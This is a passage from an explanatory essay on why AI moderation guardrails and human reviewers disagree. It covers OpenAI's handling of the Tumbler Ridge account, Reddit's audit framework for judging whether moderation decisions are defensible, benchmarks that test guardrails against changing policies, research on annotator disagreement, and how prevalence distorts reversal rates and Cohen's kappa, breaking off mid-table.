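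The reviewers and the guardrail agreed that the account broke the policy, and OpenAI banned it but did not contact the police. According to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), the company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

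The known disagreement was among people. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it. The killer later used another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. It is unknown whether a guardrail ever flagged that account.

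British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. The province alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether a call would have prevented it depends on what the police would have found and been able to do.

OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold at the time. It has since loosened its criteria, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

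A log that recorded only whether the guardrail and the reviewers found a violation would count this case as an agreement, so the disagreement rate would not reflect the dispute over calling the police. The case also does not show a guardrail outperforming people, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the software recommended a referral. A fair test of the reviewers would consider this decision, which looks plainly wrong in hindsight, along with the other violent conversations they read and chose not to report, most of which may have led to nothing.

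## The third view: the written rule is unclear

On the third view, many disagreements arise because the written rule doesn't give one right answer, so the policy text needs fixing. For instance, a ban on insults that doesn't mention banter gives some support both to removing the comment under the friend's photograph and to restoring it. The first two views assume that every item has one right answer, which either the guardrail or the reviewer missed.

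### Using disagreements to rewrite the policy

OpenAI built a procedure around this idea in 2023, with GPT-4 as the guardrail. Policy experts write a rule, pick a few examples and label them. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its label, look for wording in the rule that allows that interpretation, and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the rule. OpenAI said this shortened a cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

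In the photograph example, the experts might label the comment as permitted while GPT-4 flags it as an insult. They could add an exception for teasing between friends, and GPT-4 should then allow similar comments in the next round. But the experts still have to judge whether the rule was unclear or GPT-4 misread it. If they change the wording after every disagreement, the policy may end up tailored to one model and one small set of examples.

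Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find unclear wording without expert labels in *CoPE*. They write a policy and have a language model reword it as much as possible while keeping its meaning. An automated labeller then applies both versions to the same content. Since the versions should mean the same thing, a mismatch suggests that the label depends on the phrasing. People review only the mismatches, revise the policy, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9. The method can't detect a misreading that the labeller makes under both versions.

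The researchers used these policies to train a small guardrail, which had an F1 of 0.88 to 0.91 on hate speech, toxic speech, sexual content and self-harm, but only 0.73 on harassment. They couldn't tell whether their harassment data was inconsistent or harassment is inherently harder to define.

Rewriting a rule helps immediately only if the guardrail takes the written rule as input, as the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) do. A traditional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so it needs retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

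Clearer wording can also make AI judges agree with one another. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and revised the rules the models disagreed on. The verdicts became significantly more consistent. They also became more consistent when the researchers instead told the models how to interpret the rules, much as courts follow settled principles for reading statutes. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, though, because the whole panel could settle on a reading that the rule's writers never intended.

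Majumdar and colleagues found a similar effect of wording on Bluesky posts. Giving models detailed rules instead of bare label definitions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. They also asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions. The models cited more similar rules when they agreed on a post's label (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is identical ordering) than when they disagreed (0.58). For example, Gemma labelled one crude sexual taunt about Christ as intolerance because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it rude because of the language.

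Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa had been 0.81 when the team labelled the posts themselves. The tasks differ, but the drop suggests that many of the disputed posts had more than one reasonable label.

### How the Reddit framework audits a decision

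In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit employees O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue that when the rules allow two decisions, scoring a guardrail against the moderator's choice counts a permitted decision as an error. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in a case as correct, while O'Herlihy and Català measure whether the rules support the guardrail's decision.

They use two language models. One acts as the guardrail and proposes to approve or remove a post. The other, the audit model, receives the post, Reddit's sitewide rules, the community's own rules and precedents, and the proposed decision. Its task is to work out whether that decision follows from the rules, whatever it would have decided itself. It answers in a fixed order:

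1. It sets out its reasoning.
2. It cites the rule on which the decision rests.
3. It rates the weight of precedent as high, medium or low.
4. It answers whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. O'Herlihy and Català call this the inverse check.
5. It assigns the decision one of three levels of defensibility.

The citation comes before the level so that the model has to choose a particular rule before it gives a verdict. The table below shows the levels when the proposed decision is to remove the comment under the photograph. The rules in the last column are invented.

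| Level | Meaning | A rule that would put the removal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robustly defensible | A rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision | "No insults, even as jokes between friends" |
| 2. Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support the decision | "No insults" |
| 3. Indefensible | No rule authorises the decision, or the reasoning uses ideas absent from the rules | "No insults, except friendly teasing" |

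Two figures summarise a set of audits:

Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 / all audited decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all audited decisions

O'Herlihy and Català set targets of at least 90% for the first and at most 15% for the second. Software may enforce the rules by itself in a community that meets both targets over at least 25 audited decisions, and people review the decisions everywhere else. Reddit would have reason to revise sitewide rules that prove highly ambiguous, and moderators would have reason to develop precedents for community rules that do. The researchers ran the framework on past decisions, and Reddit had not put it into production.

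They don't want every rule to be as specific as possible. Reddit leaves its policies open on purpose, they write, because overly specific rules create loopholes and a principle can cover situations nobody foresaw. He and colleagues give another reason from lawmaking, where people who disagree can often all vote for the same vague wording. The Ambiguity Index is meant to show where that openness makes automation risky.

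### What the audits found

O'Herlihy and Català audited more than 193,000 decisions with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model from 2025. They used a random sample from 398 communities, which resembled ordinary traffic, and a balanced sample with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audited decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
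| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Matched the moderator but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

On the random sample, the guardrail scored 45.7% against moderators' decisions (F1) and 92.3% against the rules (the Defensibility Index). This gap of 46.6 points is the main result, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because F1 ignores posts that the guardrail and moderator both approved and the Defensibility Index counts them. In the balanced sample, the guardrail and moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. This agreement rate is 21 points below the Defensibility Index of 87.3%, while F1 is 33 points below it.

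The audit model classified 1,311 of those 6,760 disagreements (19.4%) as guardrail errors. In the other 5,449 (80.6%), it found support in the rules for the guardrail's decision. If those audits are right, these 5,449 disagreements were not guardrail failures.

Roughly 1,150 of the guardrail's decisions (5.8%) matched the moderator's but had no basis in the rules, almost as many as the 1,311 errors among the disagreements. Disputed decisions were about twice as likely to be indefensible as agreed ones (19% compared with about 9%), but anyone who checked only disagreements would have missed nearly half of the indefensible decisions.

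#### How many disagreements came from unclear rules

The 80.6% combines cases where the rules allowed both decisions with cases where the guardrail followed the written rule and the moderator applied an unwritten norm, so it isn't the share of disagreements that unclear rules caused. O'Herlihy and Català don't give separate figures for the two, but their other results allow a rough upper limit on that share.

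The Ambiguity Index of 24.9% means that the inverse check came back "yes" for about 4,950 decisions in the balanced sample. About 2,500 decisions in that sample were indefensible. In the random sample, the inverse check came back "yes" for 86% to 90% of indefensible decisions. If the same rate applied to the balanced sample, about 2,200 of the 4,950 would be indefensible, and the rules would support both the guardrail's choice and its opposite in the other 2,700 or so. Even if the guardrail and moderator disagreed on all of these, they would make up only 40% of the 6,760 disagreements.

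In at least another 40%, then, the audit model found that the rules supported the guardrail, not the moderator. Some of those moderators may have made mistakes, as the second view predicts. Others may have known something about the community that nobody had written down, which is closer to the first view's argument from context.

### The same decisions under fuller rules

The best evidence for the third view comes from r/AskReddit, a large community where people post questions for others to answer. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them in three layers: short titles, a sidebar with brief descriptions and examples, and a wiki with exceptions and worked cases. O'Herlihy and Català had the audit model judge the same 37,286 decisions three times, changing only how much of the rules it saw.

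| Rule text | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Titles and sidebar | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full wiki | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The fuller text cut ambiguity from 18.2% to 7.4%, and the brief descriptions in the sidebar accounted for most of that reduction. Ambiguity fell most for removals, from 32.0% to 10.2%. An approval requires only that the content breaks no rule, but a removal needs a rule that authorises it, and a title such as "No questions seeking professional advice" may not settle whether a particular question counts. The number of indefensible decisions also fell by a quarter, so the fuller text supplied a basis for some decisions that had seemed to have none.

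The decisions and the audit model stayed the same, so the change in wording must have caused the change in the audits, apart from some random variation between runs. Neither the guardrails nor the moderators made any new decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that fuller rules would make them disagree less. r/AskReddit also has unusually well-developed rules. In some of these cases the rule was already clear to anyone who opened the wiki, and the remedy would be to give the guardrail the whole text.

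### Whether the audit model is a fair judge

All these results rely on the audit model's judgment. On the balanced sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as both guardrail and auditor, so it assessed its own decisions. O'Herlihy and Català reply that if the auditor were biased toward the guardrail's decisions, the Defensibility Index would be low. But such a bias would raise the index, because the auditor would accept too many of the guardrail's decisions, and the index they found was high.

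Language models can be very lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If the Reddit auditor accepted 96% of defensible decisions and caught only 25% of indefensible ones, a true defensibility of 59% would show up as the 87.3% measured on the balanced sample:

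0.96 × 0.59 + 0.75 × 0.41 ≈ 0.87

Auditing moderation is a different task, and the Reddit auditor may well be stricter. To find out, someone would have to compare its verdicts with independent ones.

#### The human check

O'Herlihy and Català did compare it with people, on 30 cases that 121 respondents rated for defensibility. They used a score computed from the probabilities that the audit model assigned to its own answers:

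score ≈ exp(0.63 × ln p − 0.36 × q)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the level it chose, and q is the probability it gave to "yes" on the inverse check. A confident, unambiguous verdict with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05 scores about 0.95. The researchers interpret the score as the probability that a decision is defensible, but p is also high when the model confidently rates a decision indefensible. Even with p = 1 and q = 1, the score is about 0.70. In the random sample, indefensible decisions averaged about 0.71 and defensible ones about 0.90, so the score separates the two groups but shouldn't be read as the probability that any single decision is defensible.

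The rank correlation between this score and the human ratings was 0.66. With 30 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. More importantly, the correlation would not change if the audit model rated every case too generously but kept the cases in the same order. A more useful measure would be how often experienced moderators, judging several hundred decisions without seeing the audit, find no basis for a decision that the model had called defensible.

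The verdicts were also unstable on hard cases. O'Herlihy and Català audited 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each, with the model's randomness set low. For 44 of the decisions, between 10% and 90% of the runs ended in "indefensible". They attribute this mainly to ambiguity in the rules, because the contrast between stable and unstable cases persisted when they increased the randomness. But a model that was bad at judging certain posts would produce the same pattern, even if the rules were clear.

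#### Errors counted as ambiguity

The Ambiguity Index can also count plain errors as ambiguity. If a guardrail removes a post that the rules plainly allow, the rules support the opposite decision, so the inverse check should return "yes". This explains why the check returned "yes" for 86% to 90% of indefensible decisions, compared with about 60% of level 2 decisions, where the rules are ambiguous.

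The effect is greatest where the guardrail performs worst. Under the heading "Policy Gaps", O'Herlihy and Català describe a group of 40 communities with a Defensibility Index of 67.7% and an Ambiguity Index of 36.0%. If the inverse check came back "yes" for 88% of the indefensible decisions there, those decisions would account for about 28 of the 36 points. Moderators who rewrote their rules in response might be changing clear rules that the guardrail had misapplied. In a second group of 65 communities, with defensibility of 92.2% and ambiguity of 23.0%, errors would account for only about 7 of the 23 points by the same calculation, so unclear rules are a much better explanation there. Calculating the Ambiguity Index from only the defensible decisions would remove most of the problem.

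#### What the gate achieves

The gate would have automated 78.6% of decisions, and O'Herlihy and Català report that it reduced risk by 64.9%. They also report that the share of indefensible decisions fell from 5.66% to 2.72%, a cut of 52%. Their reported risk reductions at the lenient, standard and strict settings all fit a calculation in which automating fewer decisions counts as reducing risk. By that measure, automating a random 77% of communities would look like a 23% reduction in risk, even if the guardrail's error rate stayed the same.

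Some of the 52% improvement is also inevitable, because the gate admits only communities where the audit model found few indefensible decisions. Chance contributes too, because a community can qualify on 25 decisions. A community with two indefensible decisions out of 25 passes at 92%, but a third would lower it to 88% and make it fail. Testing the gate on later decisions from the same communities would show how much of the improvement lasts.

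### When small clauses change the answer

Fuller rules reduce ambiguity, but they also give people and guardrails more to get wrong. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with PolicyShiftBench, which pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. Each image appears under seven or eight combinations of policies on average, and nearly all the images are permitted under some combinations and prohibited under others.

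A photograph of a nude classical statue, for example, is acceptable under the benchmark's general social media policy, which exempts art. The family policy has no exemption for art, so it prohibits the photograph. The lingerie shop's policy also prohibits it, although that policy allows product photographs of sex toys. To produce the reference labels, Song and colleagues had three AI models record what each image contained, took the majority answer, and used fixed computer rules to apply each policy to those facts. Each test case applies seven policies at once, covering subjects from nudity to privacy, and an image fails if it breaks any of them.

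People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. When people saw the labels, they considered 95% of them reasonable. Even if every rejected label was wrong and explained one apparent mistake, people still misjudged 5% to 7% of the cases. Song and colleagues conclude that a case with a sound label can still be easy to get wrong when a small clause decides it. The reviewers were internal, and professionals who work with one policy every day might do better.

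Guardrails did much worse. The researchers' Policy Shift Score measures whether a guardrail follows the policy. It uses pairs of cases in which the same image is permitted under one policy and prohibited under another, and gives credit only if the guardrail gets both right. A guardrail that blocked everything would score zero, although its F1 would be about 67% because half of the cases are violations.

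| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | not reported |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |

The decisions of two specialised guardrails, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard, hardly changed when the policy changed. When one of them disagrees with a reviewer who has read the rule, the guardrail probably applied its own general standard for unsafe content. This is the kind of guardrail mistake the first view describes, and clearer wording of the rule would do little to prevent it.

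The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on images, each paired with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. The model was 86.3% accurate on policies from the families used in its training and 69.9% accurate on policies from new families, where Gemini reached 78.3%. The results on new families would matter more to a service that often rewrites its rules.

The benchmark's social media policy is unclear. It prohibits exposed genitals except in art, cultural customs or sport, but its list of permitted content includes medical and educational material, so an anatomical drawing is both prohibited and permitted. The computer rule blocks the drawing, and a person who read the same policy and allowed it would be marked wrong.

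OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises people writing guardrail policies to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to include examples close to the boundary. It also reports that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, worked best in early tests, although the model can handle around 10,000 tokens. Meta's and Bluesky's policies are far longer than 600 tokens, yet Majumdar and colleagues got better results from Bluesky's detailed rules than from short definitions. The best length therefore probably varies with the model and the rules.

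When a rule remains ambiguous, OpenAI recommends sending the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer then has to decide a question the policy leaves open, and another reviewer might decide it differently.

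## The fourth view: people themselves are divided

Two reviewers can know the same facts about a post and understand the rule the same way, yet disagree about whether the post should stay online. According to the fourth view, many insults, satirical posts and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group now use among themselves) have no single correct label, because people weigh offence against free expression differently. A guardrail that always matches the majority will therefore still make decisions that many people think are wrong.

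People can disagree about a decision even when the rule is clear. The rule "No insults, even as jokes between friends" requires every reviewer to remove the comment under the photograph, but someone who values banter will still think the removal is wrong. Reddit's Ambiguity Index, which measures how often the rules would support either decision, can't detect this kind of disagreement.

One way to tell real division from confusion is to clarify the wording and see whether people still disagree. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, though the definition may have been a poor one. A better definition could also hide real division. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon suggests that people given a precise definition may suppress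 their real views to give the "right" answer. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements, corrected their errors and marked which of the remaining disagreements came from a difference in perspective, but they often found it hard to tell errors from differences in perspective.

### A six-to-four split

Suppose ten people judge a satirical post that mocks a preacher. Six would remove it and four would keep it. The guardrail leaves it up, as the four would.

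A majority label records only that the post is a violation. The guardrail's decision to leave the post up counts as a false negative, just as it would if all ten people had wanted it removed. Removing it would have counted as entirely correct, even though four of the ten would have objected.

| | Guardrail keeps the post | Guardrail removes the post |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score against the majority label | 0% | 100% |
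| Score against each person's judgment | 40% | 60% |

No guardrail can satisfy more than 60% of these people. One of the ten, picked at random to review the more popular decision, would reverse it 40% of the time. Two picked at random would disagree 53% of the time (24 of the 45 possible pairs). The majority label also depends on who judges the post. Under Meta's method of two labellers and a tiebreaker, three people drawn at random from these ten would decide to keep the post a third of the time.

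The majority label also doesn't show which reviewers were outvoted. Everyone loses occasionally if the minority changes from post to post, but if it is always the same people, a guardrail trained on the majority labels will learn to label posts against their judgment.

### Separating opinion from inconsistency

Some of the disagreement in a six-to-four split may come from carelessness or a passing mood. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution to remove this inconsistency and score a classifier against each person's stable opinion. They call this opinion the primary label, which is the label a person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

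They applied the method to a public dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each of which 4 to 10 people had labelled as toxic or not. Some people had labelled the same comment more than once. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often an answer differs from the person's primary label. If people contradict themselves at a rate r when asked twice, the chance f that any one answer is a slip is f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 29.1%, so f was about 17.6%.
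2. Correct the split. With two possible labels, the stable share is (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f). For an observed 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. A six-to-four split therefore becomes roughly 65 to 35.
3. Draw ten labels at random from the corrected split. These become the answer key for that comment.
4. Compare the classifier's one decision with all ten labels.

Correcting for accidental errors makes the majority larger in this example, because such errors move any split closer to even. After the correction, more than a third of people still hold the minority view.

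The researchers evaluated a hypothetical perfect classifier, which always gives the majority's answer, and a real one built on a popular design from a public competition. They measured precision, recall and ROC AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
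| Perfect classifier, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect classifier, individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real classifier, individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The recall of 0.494 means that about half of the stable "toxic" judgments were about comments that most raters considered acceptable. Inconsistency explains little of the drop, since the perfect classifier's ROC AUC was 0.697 before correcting for it and 0.734 after. A perfect classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7% on a task with clear answers, which was to decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

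The exact figures depend on how the researchers estimated f. A second method, which infers each person's slips from the answers of similar raters, gave a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. A classifier could also exceed 0.734, which the researchers treat as the upper limit, by giving graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because it could then rank divided comments between the clearly toxic and the clearly harmless ones.

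The real classifier was an older kind of neural network, so its scores don't show how accurate current guardrails are. But better software can't remove the disagreement among raters, and that disagreement limits any system that makes one decision per comment for everyone.

### Whether the division follows social groups

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, compared the judgments of 16,221 people in the United States on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comment, the predicted probability of wanting it removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents. Women and Asian respondents did not see the comments as more toxic than men and White respondents did. These groups seem to differ over what a platform should do about a toxic comment,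 which is consistent with a difference in values.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams with different makeups. They drew teams of 20 from the respondents, let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each demographic group perceived. As men rose from 10% to 90% of the team, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When teams mirrored the US population, Black respondents and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents still had the smallest reductions.

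The respondents gave their personal opinions rather than applying a platform's rules. The dataset also deliberately includes many comments that people disagree about. The simulation therefore shows how the choice of labellers could skew a guardrail, but not how much it has skewed any guardrail in use.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails and language models against human ratings. In the study, 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The researchers then measured how far each system's scores were from people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

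| System | Average error |
|---|---:|
| Random scores | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no verdict | 0.403 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average ratings | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the person's own ratings | 0.196 |

WildGuard, a guardrail built to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, did slightly worse than random scores when it gave a yes-or-no verdict. The test penalizes such verdicts because neither answer can come close to a rating of 50. GPT-4.1 improved very little when given 100 average ratings, but a good deal when given 100 ratings by the person whose judgments it had to predict. GPT-5 did about as well with the same help (0.195). People therefore differ in ways that a model can learn, although some of the gain may come from learning that one person rates everything high and another low.

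Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. A reviewer's gender or politics is therefore a poor guide to what they will think of a particular prompt.

It is also hard to guess whose views a system will follow. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. But *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which compared language models with groups of raters, found that on three datasets the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

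### Reclaimed slurs

People disagree about posts containing slurs even when they belong to the group that the slur targets. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people rate 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. Each rater belonged to the community historically targeted by the slur they judged. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at most 0.33 on any question. When raters imagined that the writer of an n-word post was Black, alpha was 0.17 on whether a moderation model should report the post.

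The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. For posts containing the n-word, the scores were closer to the judgments of raters who assumed the writer was not Black. The average gap between the classifier's score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.14 for these raters and 0.42 for those who assumed the writer was Black.

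The sample was small, with six raters for the n-word, and the researchers recruited through networks for people who work in AI. Some disagreements also came from missing context. Two people read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw nonsense. More information might have settled that case, but it would do less to resolve the differences that raters traced in interviews to their own histories with the words.

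### Choosing a jury

If no label suits everyone, a service can at least decide openly whose judgments its guardrail should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for doing this. It uses nearly the same data that Chen and Lee later analysed, with 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

The system predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment, based on the text, their earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. An operator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black members. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median jury's result as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. For the post about the preacher,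 an operator could see whether replacing one or two jurors would reverse the decision on the post.

A conventional classifier's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by an average of 0.90 points, and the jury model's by 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. For Asian raters it fell from 0.83 to 0.62. A version of the model given raters' groups but not their individual histories had an overall average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling raters as individuals.

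The researchers also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar services to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, and their verdicts differed from the conventional classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the change of model rather than the change of jurors. Running the jury model with the original mix of raters would have separated the two effects.

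Today an operator might ask a language model to play each juror. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, tried this for hate speech and found that the models tended toward the aggregate view even when told to take a particular person's perspective. A jury of such personas could be much less diverse than its description suggests.

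### Why a platform might overrule both sides

The main objection to this view is that a platform must still make one decision about each post, even if 60% of reviewers would remove it and 40% would leave it up. It writes rules so that the outcome won't depend on which reviewer sees the post. If the policy bans mockery of religious figures, all ten people should remove the post about the preacher, whatever they think of the joke. Some opinions also deserve no weight, such as that of a rater who sees nothing wrong with racial abuse.

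Evidence suggests that rules narrow the division. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that demographic groups of crowd workers agreed little with one another, unlike expert raters working from guidelines. People also usually matched the reference labels in the tests with detailed image policies. Studies that ask for personal opinions probably overstate how often trained reviewers would disagree. But training doesn't always bring agreement. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of one popular subreddit disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

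Defenders of the fourth view can accept that there must be one decision and still ask who chose it. A ban on religious mockery sides with the six, and an exemption for satire sides with the four. Buying a guardrail can also mean choosing one set of contested judgments over another. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) compared two models that a large US technology company was considering for a guardrail and found that they barely agreed on controversial questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09. Gordon's advice, quoted by Stanford HAI, is to accept that some people will be unhappy and think carefully about "whom you are making unhappy".

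Stating the choice of jury doesn't justify it, since an operator could pick a jury to get the verdicts it wants, but it does give users something specific to argue with. In Chen and Lee's simulation, LGB respondents were less well protected than others until LGB people made up about 40% of the moderators, far above their share of the population. When a majority of five moderators decided each comment, the share needed was about 70%. A service that wants its moderators to mirror the public would therefore choose a different team from one that wants to protect every group equally, and would owe its users a reason for the choice.

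## How disagreement is measured, and what a rate can show

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flags and reverse 100 of them. The guardrail may have been wrong all 100 times, or it may have been right about every flag and careless reviewers overturned one in ten. Alternatively, 200 of the flags may concern banter that the rule doesn't cover, or satire that divides people evenly, so that reviewers are as likely to reverse each of those flags as to uphold it. The reversal rate is 10% in all four cases, so the rate alone can't show which one is true. The rate can also change when the guardrail and the reviewers stay the same.

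### How prevalence changes the reversal rate

In the million-message example, reviewers who check every flag and make no mistakes reverse 4,950 of 13,950 flags, or 35.5%.

If abuse during an election or a football final raises the prevalence of violations from 1% to 5%, the reversal rate falls to 9.5%, even though the guardrail still catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted messages.

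| | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| False positives | 4,950 | 4,750 |
| False negatives | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Reversal rate, among flagged messages | 35.5% | 9.5% |
| Disagreement rate, among all messages | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The guardrail had become neither far more accurate nor worse. A manager who saw only the review queue would think it was far more accurate, while one who had blind reviewers judge all the messages would see disagreement rise by almost two-thirds and might think it had got worse.

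For a guardrail with recall r that wrongly flags a share f of permitted content, at prevalence v,

reversal rate = f(1 − v) / (f(1 − v) + rv)

A rise in v lowers the reversal rate even if r and f stay constant, and it can hide a real decline in the guardrail's performance. If recall fell to 80% and the rate of wrong flags doubled to 1% during the wave of abuse, the guardrail would make 40,000 correct flags and 9,500 wrong ones. Its reversal rate would be 19%, well below the original 35.5%. To find out whether a guardrail has changed, a service has to track r and f separately, and it can't estimate r from flagged items alone.

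The same uncertainty affects counts of removals. In the example, the number of flags more than triples although the guardrail does not change. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, the DSA Observatory asked whether Meta's enforcement had jumped because its system had begun to remove permitted posts. If so, more users might have appealed, but the number of appeals stayed level. The DSA Observatory also checked how many appeals succeeded, because a steady number of appeals could include a growing number against wrongful removals.

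### What Cohen's kappa adds

When violations are rare, two judges agree most of the time simply because both pass nearly everything. A guardrail that never flagged anything would agree with perfect reviewers on 99% of the messages in the original example. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own flag rate but chose the items to flag at random. A negative kappa means the judges agree less often than they would by chance.

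At 1% prevalence, the guardrail flags 1.395% of messages and the reviewers find violations in 1%. By chance, both would flag 0.01395 × 0.01 of the messages and both would pass 0.98605 × 0.99, which gives pₑ = 0.9763. They actually agree on 0.9941, so

κ = (0.9941 − 0.9763) / (1 − 0.9763) ≈ 0.75

At 5% prevalence, pₒ is 0.9903 and pₑ is 0.9052, so kappa is about 0.90. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement because the guardrail that never flags anything would score 0. But kappa also depends on prevalence, and here it rises from 0.75 to 0.90 although the guardrail hasn't changed. A rule that kappa must reach 0.8 would therefore fail this guardrail in a month with the lower prevalence and pass it in a month with 5%.

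A high agreement rate can also conceal a good deal of disagreement about which items are violations. Suppose two automated judges check 400 chatbot responses and agree on 90.25% of them, with these results:

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
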